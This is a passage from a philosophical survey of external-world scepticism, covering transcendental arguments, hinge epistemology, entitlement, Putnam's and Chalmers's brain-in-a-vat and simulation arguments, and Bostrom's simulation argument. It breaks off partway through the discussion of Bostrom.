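According to Stroud, we can get from what we must believe to what is true in only two ways. One is *verificationism*, the view that a sentence has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. The other is idealism, which denies that there is a gap between how the world is and how we must think of it. Either view would answer the sceptic without a transcendental argument. Kant may have relied on idealism, since he held that space belongs to how things appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves. If so, the outer objects whose existence he proved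 are less independent of us than the ones the sceptic doubts.

Stroud's objection does not prove that every transcendental argument must fail. He accepted that thinking in one way may require thinking in another, but he did not explain why a connection between ways of thinking is easier to establish than one between thought and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the analogy that if we know how our lungs work, we can work out what the air must be like. The analogy may not help much, since we learned how lungs work by examining bodies that we took to be real. Some philosophers are still trying to rescue ambitious transcendental arguments. Schüz wants to overturn the consensus that favours Stroud, and *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty* (de Sá Pereira, 2022) defends Kant's argument as one about what is true, not merely about what we believe.

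Transcendental arguments face another difficulty that does not depend on Stroud's objection. Someone who distrusts perception has no obvious reason to trust a philosopher's judgment about what experience requires. If we could reassure them about that judgment, we could probably reassure them about perception in the same way, without the transcendental argument.

Stroud later suggested that these arguments still have some value. If every thinker must believe in enduring objects, we could never discover that anyone's belief in them was false, because we would have to give up that belief ourselves and so stop believing anything at all. He admitted that this might not seem very reassuring, since the belief could still be false.

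### Wittgenstein's hinges

Moore said that he *knew* he had hands, but Wittgenstein thought "knew" was the wrong word. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein imagines a blind man asking him whether he has two hands. Wittgenstein would not look to make sure, because if he doubted that he had hands, he would have no reason to trust his eyes about it. In normal circumstances, no evidence he could offer for having hands is more certain than the fact that he has them.

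Wittgenstein thought that all inquiry relies on certainties that the inquirer does not question: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A chemist who doubts a result may check the scales, the purity of the sample or the notes, but does not wonder whether the laboratory exists. A geologist who dates a rock takes for granted that the earth has existed for a long time. If the geologist doubted this, measurements of the rock would no longer be evidence of its age.

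Wittgenstein thought it belongs to the logic of inquiry that some things are not in doubt, as Coliva (2020) explains in *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology*. In the passage about the door, he explicitly rejects the practical reading, on which we have to assume something because we cannot check everything. More time or patience would not let us do without these hinges.

On the most common reading, hinges are like rules that determine what counts as evidence for what, so nobody can know, justify or reasonably doubt them. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, agree that hinges are not knowledge but disagree about whether they are propositions. Moyal-Sharrock thinks they are not, because a proposition must be capable of being true or false, and a rule is neither. We can put a hinge into words, as we can a rule, but we show our certainty in what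 we do, for instance when we reach for a cup without wondering whether it is there.

Wittgenstein had two complaints about sceptical doubts. First, ordinary doubt needs a reason, such as poor light or a friend who likes practical jokes, and the sceptic has none. Second, he thought that a doubt without reasons is meaningless, and seems meaningful only because the sceptic borrows words that people use elsewhere to express real doubts.

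The second complaint is hard to believe. People who watch *The Matrix* seem to understand what its hero discovers. Coliva defends a theory based on hinges but drops the claim that sceptical doubts are meaningless, because it depends on a view of language that most philosophers now reject. The first complaint is better, but a sceptic need not claim to have a positive reason to think we are in a vat. The sceptic asks whether we have any reason to think we are not, and Wittgenstein's answer seems to be that we have none and could not have any.

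### Could other people have other hinges?

If hinges need no justification, it seems any group could protect its favourite beliefs by calling them hinges. Wittgenstein, who saw this problem, imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and asks whether we could call them wrong without using our own way of thinking to attack theirs. He says that persuasion begins where reasons end, and compares this to the work of missionaries.

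Many hinges vary. Around 1950 it was a hinge that nobody had been on the moon, and now it is a hinge for many people that some have. Moyal-Sharrock distinguishes *local* hinges like these from *universal* ones, which everyone who makes sense must share. Her list of universal hinges includes "I have a brain" and "Humans cannot turn into birds". But Fortney (2019), in *Universal Hinges and the Bounds of Sense*, points out that people lived and talked sensibly before anyone had discovered brains, and that a community might never have seen a bird. He proposes a stricter test, on which a hinge is universal only if a person could not take part in ordinary human conversation without it. He thinks "There is an external world" and "I am not the only person that exists" pass this test, but "I have a brain" does not.

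The external world has an advantage over the oracle. People who consult an oracle have to find its temple, hear its answer and discuss it with each other, so they rely on an external world just as physicists do, but physicists do not have to rely on the oracle. Treating the external world as a hinge therefore does not commit anyone to accepting every other supposed hinge.

However, this does not escape Stroud's objection. Even if everyone who talks must take an external world for granted, it follows only that nobody can sensibly deny its existence in conversation, not that it exists. The hinges that everyone shares are also few and very general. "There is an external world" may be among them, but it is less clear that "My senses are mostly accurate" is, and without the second a person cannot learn much about the world by looking.

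### Entitlement

Wright tries to show that taking the world for granted is reasonable as well as unavoidable. In 2004 he argued that we have *entitlements*, which are rights to accept something without evidence for it. Suppose I want to find out whether there is coffee in my cup. I look, and in doing so I presuppose that my eyes are working and that I am not in the middle of a long, coherent dream. According to Wright, I am entitled to a presupposition like this when

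1. the inquiry is indispensable, or at least valuable enough to me,
2. I have no particular reason to think that the presupposition is false, and
3. any attempt to justify the presupposition would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The third condition stops a reasoner from claiming entitlement to presuppositions they could check. I can check the kitchen clock against another clock, so I have no entitlement of this kind to trust it, but I cannot check all my senses at once without using them. The second condition means that I can lose an entitlement, for instance by learning that somebody has drugged my coffee.

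Wright says that the proper attitude to basic presuppositions, such as that there is an external world, is trust, which does not require evidence as belief does. He concedes to the sceptic that we have no evidence that our most basic presuppositions are likely to be true, but he denies that only evidence can make it reasonable to accept something. He describes this reply as damage limitation.

Coliva objects that Wright's entitlements are really practical reasons. A warrant for believing something normally makes it more likely to be true, but an entitlement does not. A student who needs to pass an exam may have a good reason to trust the textbook, but needing to pass doesn't make the textbook more accurate. Coliva notes that trusting something involves accepting it as true, but this only describes what trust is and doesn't make the thing trusted more likely to be true.

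Another objection is that the weakness of an assumption may spread to everything that rests on it. Wright calls this the *leaching* problem. Suppose that, if my senses are working normally, my experience makes it 98 per cent probable that there is a cup in front of me. Suppose also that I have no evidence about whether they are working normally, and am therefore only 50 per cent confident that they are. Then, ignoring the chance that a cup is there by luck, I should be only about 49 per cent confident that there is one, which is no better than guessing.

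To avoid this, Wright needs entitlement to permit me to be nearly certain that my senses are working normally, rather than just to assume it cautiously. But this is the high prior probability that White asked dogmatists to provide, and entitlement provides it without giving any reason to think it is accurate. If entitlement permits only modest confidence, that weakness spreads to the beliefs that rest on it, and if it permits high confidence, a sceptic will ask why the value of an inquiry should make anyone confident that its presuppositions are true.

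The inquiry's value seems a poor basis for confidence. But Wright can reply that everyone, including the sceptic, has to start with some degree of confidence before having any evidence, and that starting at 50 per cent needs a defence as much as starting at 99 per cent does.

### Coliva's rules of the game

Coliva thinks Wright was wrong to look for a special kind of justification. On her view, nobody knows that there is an external world, and nobody has any justification for the claim, whether from evidence or otherwise. Accepting it is still rational, because accepting it is part of what reasoning from evidence is. She proposes that it is rational to accept something if evidence justifies it, or if it cannot be justified but accepting it makes it possible to justify other things.

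She compares the sceptic to someone who thinks that the rules of a game are not part of the game because they are not moves in it. In chess I can ask whether moving my bishop was a sensible move, but it makes no sense to ask this about the rule that bishops go diagonally, because the rule is not a move. Similarly, I can ask whether my experience justifies my belief that there is a cup, but "there is an external world" is one of the rules that let experiences justify such beliefs at all.

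Her position is between Pryor's and Wright's. Unlike Pryor, she thinks the experience of a cup is not enough to justify believing that there is a cup, because the person also has to take the external world for granted. Unlike Wright, she thinks the person needs no warrant for doing so. She also thinks this answers the underdetermination argument, because for someone who accepts the hinges, an experience as of a tree is a reason to believe that there is a tree, rather than that a brain in a vat is hallucinating one.

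One problem with this view is that closure fails. I can be justified in believing that I have a hand, and see that this implies an external world, without being justified in believing that there is an external world. Coliva replies that closure fails only when the conclusion is a very general hinge, so it still holds for the juror and zoo cases and nearly everything else people argue about. This exception is narrower than Dretske's, but it still leaves a person asserting something strange.

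The comparison with games is also weaker than it first seems. Reasoning from evidence, unlike chess, is supposed to tell us about the world, so we can ask whether its rules lead us to the truth. If people built a practice around the oracle, they could say that trusting it was part of what *they* meant by rationality. Coliva can reply that a sceptic who asks whether our rules lead to the truth is no longer doubting particular beliefs but rationality itself. That is right, but some sceptics would be happy to doubt rationality.

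### Are hinges beliefs?

Pritchard keeps closure and argues that it does not apply to hinges. He understands closure as a principle about extending knowledge by reasoning: if I know one thing, competently deduce another from it, and so come to believe the second, then I know the second too. According to Pritchard, nobody becomes certain that there is an external world by deducing it from the fact that there is a tree in the garden. He also argues that nobody *believes* it in the relevant sense, because a belief responds to reasons and this certainty does not. If I discovered that I had no reason to believe that my train leaves at noon, I would stop believing it, but discovering that I have no reason to believe in an external world leaves me just as certain as before.

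For Pritchard, then, a hinge is not an assumption. A detective can assume that the butler is lying, to see where this leads, while having no opinion about whether he is. Pritchard thinks we cannot be neutral in this way about whether we are radically mistaken about everything. We are certain that we are not, and he thinks this one certainty underlies the more specific ones, such as my certainty that I have hands.

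This is a plausible description of how people are, but it may not help with closure. The sceptic can restate closure as a principle about what my reasons support, whatever attitude I take to the conclusion, and the argument works just as well. If I have good reasons to think that there is a tree, and a tree cannot exist without an external world, it is natural to ask whether I also have good reasons to think that there is an external world. Coliva similarly suspects that Pritchard has shown only that we cannot *gain* support for a hinge by such reasoning, which is a failure of transmission and does not affect closure.

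Pritchard uses disjunctivism to answer the underdetermination argument. Coliva thinks this is unnecessary and foreign to Wittgenstein's thinking. Wittgenstein complained that people forget the expression "I thought I knew", and she takes him to mean that our reasons for ordinary knowledge can always turn out to be inadequate. For the disjunctivist, by contrast, seeing a tree guarantees that the tree is there.

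### Is there anything to lose?

A more openly practical argument follows a model that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in the 1930s for *induction*, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that induction works, but he argued that if any method of prediction works, induction will. Even if only a clairvoyant could foresee the future, people who used induction would eventually notice that the clairvoyant was usually right. If there are no regularities to find, no method works, and we lose nothing by trying induction. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a trail with his stick. The man does not know that the trail leads to safety, but he follows it because if he can get out at all, he will do it that way.

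We can construct a similar argument for the external world:

| | There is an external world | There is no external world |
|---|---|---|
| I assume that there is one | I can learn about it and act in it | I am mistaken, but there was nothing to learn |
| I do not assume it | I learn nothing about it | I avoid the mistake, but gain nothing else |

Assuming a world seems to be at least as good in both columns, except for the mistake in the second. Whether it "costs nothing" depends on how much that mistake matters. If there is no world, I am wrong about cups, trees, my friends and thousands of other things. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1 point, a false one costs *c* points, and having no belief scores 0. If the probability that there is a world like the one I assume is *p*, then believing is better than not believing only when

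p > c / (1 + c).

If false beliefs are not bad at all, any probability above zero is enough to justify the assumption. If they are as bad as true beliefs are good, the probability has to be above one half, and if they are nine times as bad, above nine tenths. The argument therefore persuades people who care much more about having true beliefs than about avoiding false ones. A typical sceptic cares a great deal about avoiding false beliefs, and would also want to know where the probability comes from.

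The comparison with induction also fails in an important respect. We can notice when inductive predictions go wrong, but a person in a perfect simulation could go on looking forever without noticing that anything was wrong. So we cannot say that looking would reveal the external world if any method would.

The argument gives more support to acting as if there were an external world than to believing that there is one. If I put my hand in a flame, it will hurt whether the flame is real or comes from a computer, so I have reason to avoid it either way. But I can avoid the flame without believing it is real, so this doesn't answer a sceptic who is asking what to believe.

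### Does scepticism undermine itself?

Rinard argues that it is irrational not to believe that we can know about the external world, rather than claiming a right to assume that it exists. On her view, someone who doubts the external world must also doubt memory, and therefore any argument too long to hold in mind at once, including the argument for scepticism.

Rinard supports the step from memory to reasoning with the example of Candace, who works carefully through a long argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. Even if her reasoning was perfect, it seems she should now suspend judgment about the conclusion. A sceptic about the past has no more right to trust memory than Candace does. Rinard compares a sceptic who still accepts the sceptical conclusion to a man who is sure his evidence does not support the belief that the stock market will rise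 8 per cent a year, but believes it anyway and invests his savings.

Rinard argues that suspending judgment about scepticism does not help the sceptic. If the sceptic believes that suspending judgment is the rational thing to do, that belief also rests on a long argument, and the sceptic is now unsure whether to trust long arguments. If the sceptic instead suspends judgment about whether it is rational, they have no reason left for their position, and no argument against believing in their hands when they see them. Rinard assumes that rationality always permits some attitude, and concludes that it requires us to believe that scepticism is false.

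Rinard's argument depends on how much a person can keep in mind at once. Someone with a much better memory could keep the whole sceptical argument in mind and accept it without contradiction. Rinard replies that we should not simply defer to such a person, because our reason for deferring would again involve a long argument. Rinard may be right, but then what rationality requires of us here depends on the size of our memory, and not on whether the sceptic's premises are true.

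Satta, in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, describes three ways for a sceptic to resist Rinard's argument. The sceptic can deny that we have knowledge but accept that we have enough justification to rely on memory. This abandons scepticism about justification, which was the more serious kind. The sceptic can also treat suspending judgment as the default, which needs no supporting argument. Finally, the sceptic can care more about having accurate beliefs than about meeting Rinard's standards of rationality, since Rinard has not shown that meeting them makes our beliefs more accurate. This third response seems to me the most damaging, because Rinard does not claim to have found a mistake in the sceptic's argument. *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) makes a similar point, and suggests that a sceptic in the ancient Pyrrhonian tradition, who aims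 to suspend judgment about everything, could welcome the result.

So Rinard shows at most that people with memories like ours cannot rationally accept all of the sceptic's premises, which could all still be true. This leaves her in much the same position as Stroud, who thought we must believe in lasting objects but could not show that there are any.

### What the assumption buys

Suppose one of these replies succeeds, and I may assume that there is an external world. I learn very little about it from this assumption, which would also be true if I were a brain in a vat. To learn anything by looking, I also need to assume that my senses are mostly accurate, which Wright and Coliva include among our basic presuppositions.

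Even the stronger assumption does not tell me whether the cup in front of me is real. Kant says that his proof concerns experience in general. To find out whether a particular experience is imaginary, he says, we have to look at its details and at how well it fits with the rest of our experience. Coliva notes that "Here is my hand" can also need checking. Someone who wakes up in hospital after an accident, with both arms in bandages, may reasonably wonder whether it is true.

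Once I assume that my senses are mostly accurate, I can make such checks in the ordinary way and count the results as evidence. But I can't work out from that assumption how the checks will come out, and in some situations they are hard to make. Suppose a trainee pilot in a very good flight simulator has lost track of whether this is a training session. She doesn't doubt that there is an external world or that her eyes work, but those assumptions don't settle whether there is a runway ahead of her.

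## If we had always been deceived, would our beliefs be false?

The sceptical arguments assume that if I were a brain in a vat, most of my beliefs about my surroundings would be false. Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers have questioned this for a brain that has always been in a vat. Putnam argued in 1981 that such a brain could not think that it was a brain in a vat. Chalmers argues that it could suspect something of the kind, but would still be right about its cups and tables. Both arguments depend on what makes a thought a thought about cups.

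### Twin Earth

*Content externalism* is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends on their surroundings as well as on what is going on inside them. A person can hold it without holding externalism about justification, and vice versa.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* retells Putnam's best-known example, from 1975. Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. His double, Toscar, lives on Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound that seems just like water but has very different molecules. The two men are alike inside (if we ignore the water in their bodies) and utter the same sentences, but Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and Toscar's refers to XYZ. Putnam thought this was already true in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. The words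 refer to different liquids because each man, and the people he learned the word from, have interacted with a different one.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam imagined a world in which every thinking being is, and always has been, a brain in a vat. Automatic machinery that came into existence by chance looks after the vats. The lack of a builder matters, because the brains might otherwise have picked up the word "vat" from someone who had seen one. We can set out the argument like this:

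1. Nobody can refer to a kind of thing without some causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which they can describe it.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has had no such contact with brains or vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words refer, if they refer to anything, to the simulated brains and vats that it seems to see, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
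4. The lifelong brain is not one of those simulated brains in a simulated vat, because the computer gives it the experience of having an ordinary body.
5. So when a lifelong brain in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it thinks something false.
6. If I am not a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false too.
7. So my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false in either case.

Putnam compared the sentence to "I do not exist". Once I am dead, other people can truly say that I do not exist, but I can never truly say it myself.

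The conclusion is that my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but the sceptic asked whether I am a brain in a vat. To answer the sceptic, I need to add that the sentence is true only if I am not a brain in a vat. This is normally trivial, but Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that I can't rely on it if I don't know whether I am speaking English or vat-English, the language of a lifelong brain in a vat. In vat-English, the sentence is true even though the speaker is a brain in a vat. David Christensen replied that I don't need to know which language I am speaking, because speakers of any language can safely drop the quotation marks around their own words.

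Christensen seems to be right, but his reply causes trouble elsewhere in the argument. If I may always say that my word "brain" refers to brains, then I may say it even while supposing that I am in a vat, so I have no reason to accept, under that supposition, that my word refers to something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument escapes this difficulty if we do not run it from a position of total doubt. Putnam himself said that the argument mixes empirical and *a priori* reasoning. He thought the sceptic had "simply stolen" the picture of brains, computers and electrical impulses from our ordinary view of the world, and so could not ask us to throw that view away while considering it. This is a fair complaint against someone who starts from modern neuroscience and ends in scepticism, but it doesn't help someone who, like Descartes, has already set aside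 every belief about physical things.

Thomas Nagel raised a different worry in 1986. If Putnam is right, a lifelong brain in a vat can't express its predicament, but it is still in one. Nagel suggested that the sceptic should say instead, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Content externalists can answer that new concepts, such as those we acquire by learning Danish, always concern the same world in space and time that we already live in, and conclude that we can make no sense of truths wholly beyond our reach. But Nagel had already granted that we could not describe such truths, and the brain in the vat could reason the same way and conclude that nothing exists outside its simulation.

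The hypothesis may also be easy to restate in words that Putnam's argument does not affect. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, calls a person *envatted* if their mind receives inputs from, and sends outputs to, a computer simulation of a world. He thinks these terms, unlike "water" and "brain", apply to anything with the right organisation, whatever it is made of. A lifelong brain in a vat could therefore truly think "I am envatted". If so, Putnam has refuted only one wording of the sceptical hypothesis.

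### Can I know what my own words mean?

Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues against a response to Putnam that he reports was widespread. According to this response, content externalism makes scepticism worse, because we would not know even our own thoughts. Oscar can't tell by reflection whether he is on Earth or Twin Earth, so it seems he can't tell whether he is thinking about H2O or XYZ.

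Content externalists usually explain the mistake as follows. Whatever makes Oscar's thought "There is water in the glass" a thought about water also makes "I believe that there is water in the glass" a thought about water. So his belief about what he thinks always matches what he thinks, and he doesn't need to do any chemistry. He doesn't know that water is H2O, but we can think about something without knowing what it consists of.

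In 1991 Michael McKinsey argued that this gives Oscar too much knowledge. Suppose Oscar knows by reflection that he has the concept of water, and knows from philosophy that nobody could have that concept unless water existed. He could then conclude that water exists without observing anything, and nobody should be able to learn about the external world that easily.

Tyler Burge's account of content externalism suggests one reply to the argument. Oscar could have had the concept of water in a world without water, for example if chemists there had a theory about a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. So he can't know by reflection that his having the concept requires water. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright offered another reply, which resembles Wright's diagnosis of Moore's proof. If "water" applied to no single kind of stuff, Oscar might only be under the illusion of having a concept. He therefore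 needs some reason to think that there is water before he can rely on having the concept, and he can't get that reason from the argument.

Wright doesn't think Putnam's argument fails in this way, because a lifelong brain in a vat is supposed to have real thoughts, though they are about something other than vats. But knowing one's thoughts in this sense is not knowing much about the world. I can know by reflection that I am thinking about a cup and still have no idea what cups ultimately are.

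### Tables made of bits

Putnam suggested in a single paragraph that if a lifelong brain in a vat has a word "tree" that refers to something in the computer, its thought "There is a tree in front of me" may well be true. Chalmers accepts the conclusion but thinks that content externalism does not establish it. Chemists who spoke of "phlogiston" were responding to a real process, but the word referred to nothing, so causal contact isn't enough for reference. And unlike "water", words such as "three", "see" and "philosopher" don't seem to change their reference with the speaker's surroundings. So Twin Earth gives no reason to think that the brain is right when it thinks "I can see three philosophers".

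Chalmers's own argument in 2003 begins with three claims that might be true of our world:

- Beneath the particles that physicists study, there is a level of bits, which a computation governs.
- Beings outside our space and time created our universe.
- Our minds are outside physical space, but receive signals from it and act on it.

None of these claims implies that there are no tables. If physicists found that electrons consist of bits, they would have learned what tables are made of. Many religious people already believe that a being outside space and time made the world, and Descartes believed that his mind was not a physical thing, but neither belief gives anyone a reason to doubt that tables exist. According to Chalmers, the hypothesis that I have always lived in a simulation is equivalent to these three claims together with the claim that the creators designed the computation to simulate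 a world. If I found out that the hypothesis was true, I should conclude that tables are made of bits, not that there are none.

One objection is that the brain believes it is walking in the sun when it is in a dark laboratory. Chalmers replies that if Descartes were right and my mind were immaterial, it would not be in any sunlight, but my belief that I was out in the sun could still be true. Similarly, Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has hair in the simulation, though his body outside it is bald. Chalmers argues that Neo's belief "I have hair" is true because it is about the only kind of hair he has ever encountered, and he has that kind.

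Another objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A perfect simulation of the Empire State Building would not weigh 331 million kilograms, and the circuits running it might weigh only a few grams. Chalmers agrees, but he argues that what "mass" refers to depends on our surroundings. He compares it with "heat", which refers to whatever around us causes sensations of heat and so on, and this turned out to be the motion of molecules. If we are not in a simulation, "mass" refers to a property that the simulated building lacks. But if we have always been in one, "mass" has always referred to a property of data, and the building in New York does have a mass of 331 million kilograms.

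### The argument from structure

In 2018, Chalmers gave a more general argument, which he also defends in his book *Reality+* (2022). It relies on *structuralism*, the view that statements about physical things are equivalent to statements about a pattern of causes and effects. On this view, mass is whatever makes objects hard to accelerate, subjects them to gravity and normally makes them feel heavy. "There is a two-kilogram object three metres from me" means that something has the value 2 for whatever plays the role of mass and, relative to me, the value 3 for whatever plays the role of distance.

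1. Every claim about physical things is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a positive claim about structure is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a positive claim about physical things is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

A *positive* claim says that something exists or has some property. The argument excludes negative claims because a simulation involves extra things, such as the computer, so "there is nothing beyond the physical universe" could be true in the ordinary world and false in the simulation. Chalmers applies the same reasoning to a demon who tracks every particle in a world, and to a lifelong dream that models a world in the same detail.

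A simulated world and an unsimulated one do not have exactly the same structure. In a simulation, a processor comes between each cause and its effect, the laws could be changed, and somebody could switch it off. Chalmers replies that we could discover the same about our own world, for instance if God sustained the laws of nature and brought about every effect, and that we would not then conclude that nothing had any mass.

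If the argument works, the sceptic can no longer treat "There is a cup here" and "I have always been in a vat" as incompatible. I therefore don't need a prior reason to think the vat is improbable, which dogmatists and supporters of the explanatory reply struggled to provide. The sceptic can still stipulate that the brain is handless or deceived, but Chalmers thinks a lifelong vat with a complete simulation does not fit that description. He needs an inference to the best explanation only to rule out the possibility that my experiences have no cause and are orderly by coincidence. That possibility seems much easier to dismiss than a well-run simulation.

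Chalmers's view is weakest on space. Many people feel they know what it is for a cup to be *out there*, a metre away, and that this is more than its having a certain place in a pattern of causes. Vogel argues that real distances differ in structure from their counterparts in a simulation, much as he earlier argued that a computer needs extra rules to make its stored distances behave like real ones. Chalmers grants that we may have some idea of space that isn't structural, but he thinks modern physics gives us good reason to doubt that anything fits it. Relativity makes lengths depend on the observer's frame of reference, and some theories treat space as derived from something else. Yet we still say that some people are six feet tall. So either our ordinary beliefs about space don't depend on that idea, or they are false even if we aren't brains in vats.

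I find this persuasive for the beliefs we need to pour coffee or build a bridge, but less so for what the person at the kitchen table wanted to know. Someone who learned that they had always lived in a simulation would probably feel that they had been badly wrong about something, and "cups are made of bits" may not fully describe their mistake. Chalmers's fallback position is that our structural beliefs, at least, would still be true, even if ordinary beliefs involve more than structure.

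True beliefs may also fall short of knowledge. In 2003, Chalmers argued that the beliefs of someone in a lifelong simulation would be mostly true. He was inclined to think they would also be knowledge if our beliefs in an ordinary world are knowledge, but he did not argue for this.

### The lonely brain in a vat

Structuralism does not protect beliefs about other people's minds. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, describes a brain whose makers died out long ago but whose simulation still runs. The brain seems to have friends, colleagues and nearly eight billion fellow humans, but each of them is produced by a program that is in effect an enormous look-up table, which lists a suitable response to every situation. Ned Block argued in 1981 that such a program could behave just like an intelligent being yet have "the intelligence of a toaster". Helton thinks it would have no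 mental life.

According to structuralism, a train is whatever runs on tracks, carries passengers and so on, or else whatever does these things in our world. If we treat joy the same way, it is whatever makes people smile, laugh and say that they are happy. The look-up table does that, so structuralism implies that the simulated friend feels joy. Helton thinks this is plainly wrong. If we found out that a look-up table had been running the trains, it would at least be unclear whether they were still trains, but if one had been controlling our friends, we would be horrified and conclude that they had never felt anything.

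*Functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, doesn't remove the difficulty. On any plausible version, joy has to interact in the right way with a person's other mental states as well as with what they perceive and do, and nobody can observe the interactions between mental states from outside. A functionalist could say that other people have minds too in a simulation detailed enough to model every brain. But I can't tell from my experience whether I am in a simulation like that or in one where mine is the only mind. Some views of consciousness make the difficulty worse. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts about Simulation Arguments*, contend that if panpsychism (roughly, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter) is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. In that case, simulated people without brains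 of their own would not be conscious.

Much of our knowledge depends on other people having minds. Helton's examples include the beliefs that a colleague is pleased to see you, that most Sandinistas aimed to end imperialism, and that the originators of free jazz wanted to challenge the conventions of bebop. Many beliefs about actions depend on minds too. A child who builds a sandcastle has to intend something. Crabs that happened to leave a castle-shaped heap on a beach would not have built a sandcastle. Neither would a simulated child with no mind, though it would still be true that the child's hands had moved some sand.

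Chalmers says that structuralism does not settle whether other people have minds, and that people outside simulations face that question too. Helton can accept this, but she claims that a reply to scepticism that leaves the question open gives us much less than we wanted. She suggests that scepticism about the external world may be two problems, one about things like trains and molecules and another about whatever depends on other people's minds. This seems right to me, and it counts against judging a reply to scepticism only by whether it vindicates our beliefs about objects like cups.

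### Deception that starts late or stops short

Putnam's and Chalmers's arguments both work only if the deception has lasted long enough to settle what the victim's words refer to. Suppose somebody moved my brain to a vat last night. I learned the word "hand" from real hands, so it still refers to them today, and my belief that I have hands is false. Many philosophers, including Wright in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992), have pointed out that Putnam's argument does not rule this out. Chalmers gives the example of a person whose captors connected them to a simulation yesterday. The person took a simulated flight to Las Vegas and now thinks they are in a casino, but they are in a laboratory in Tucson.

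How much a person gets wrong depends on when the deception began and how much of a world it includes:

| Situation | Beliefs that are mostly true | Beliefs that are mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Always in a complete simulation | Everyday beliefs about physical things | A few theoretical ones, such as that particles are the most basic things |
| Connected to a simulation yesterday | Those about earlier life and general facts, such as that Paris is in France | Those about present surroundings |
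| Created yesterday, in a new simulation, with memories already in place | Those about present surroundings | Those about the past |
| Always in a simulation of one small area | Those about things nearby | Those about things far away |
| Experiences with no cause at all | Almost none about the external world | Almost all |

Chalmers concludes that the situation in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose home town is a television set full of actors, is worse than a lifelong simulation. Truman's tables and chairs are real, but he is badly wrong about his neighbours and everything beyond the set.

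Some defenders of Putnam's argument, including Putnam himself in 1998, answer the worry about recent envatment by pointing out that surgeons don't know how to keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it a convincing world. If I lived an ordinary life until someone took my brain, I learned about medicine from the real world, and what I learned is good evidence that nobody could have done it. So the reply doesn't beg the question about a recent vat, as it would about a lifelong one, though it can't rule out a secret technique. It doesn't help against dreams, which are also a recent deception but don't require surgery.

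Neither argument helps a trainee pilot who has lost track of whether she is in a flight simulator. She learned the word "runway" from real runways, so if she is in the simulator, her belief that there is a runway ahead is false. Chalmers admits that a sceptic could threaten all our knowledge by raising a different local possibility for each belief, such as that the zebra we see is a painted mule. Each such doubt is easier to live with than the doubt that we are brains in vats, because we can use our other beliefs to check it. The pilot can remember whether she climbed a staircase into a training building this morning, or ask her instructor.

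## Could the evidence itself suggest that we are deceived?

The trainee pilot has reason to wonder whether her runway is real, since she knows that trainees use flight simulators. Most sceptical hypotheses have no such evidence behind them. Nobody has ever found a brain in a vat, so a person who can justify a low prior probability for vats, perhaps by appeal to simplicity, can dismiss them. But two arguments start from what scientists believe about computers or about the universe, and conclude that people with experiences like ours may mostly be living in simulations or remembering things that never happened.

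### Bostrom's simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the better known of the two in 2003, in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* He assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious, so a detailed enough simulation of a person would have experiences. He estimated that an *ancestor simulation*, his term for a simulation of every human mind in history, would take at most about 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could finish in a millionth of a second.

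Suppose that a fraction f of civilisations at our stage go on to run ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs N of them on average. If every civilisation and every simulation contains the same number of people, there are fN simulated people for each unsimulated one. The share of people who are simulated is therefore

share = fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If only one civilisation in a billion does so, fN is 0.001 and the share is about 0.001.

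Because N could be so large, the share will be close to 1 unless f is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run them do so.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He did not argue that we live in a simulation. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly equally among the three claims, which makes the probability that we are in a simulation about one third.

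McCabe disputes the assumption about consciousness, arguing in *Universe creation on a computer* that a digital simulation is only a physical process in the computer's components, so nobody could live in one. The argument also depends on the assumption about population. In the first example, the share would drop from 0.999 to about a half if the 999 civilisations that never run simulations were each a thousand times as populous as the one that does. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged this gap in 2011 and proposed ways to repair the argument.

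### From the share to one's own case

Even if 99.9 per cent of people like me live in simulations, I need a further principle to conclude that I probably do. Bostrom proposes that if I know what share of people like me are simulated, and have no evidence about whether I am one of them, my confidence that I am should equal that share. He compares this to learning that some percentage of people carry a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. Someone who has not been tested should be that confident of carrying it.

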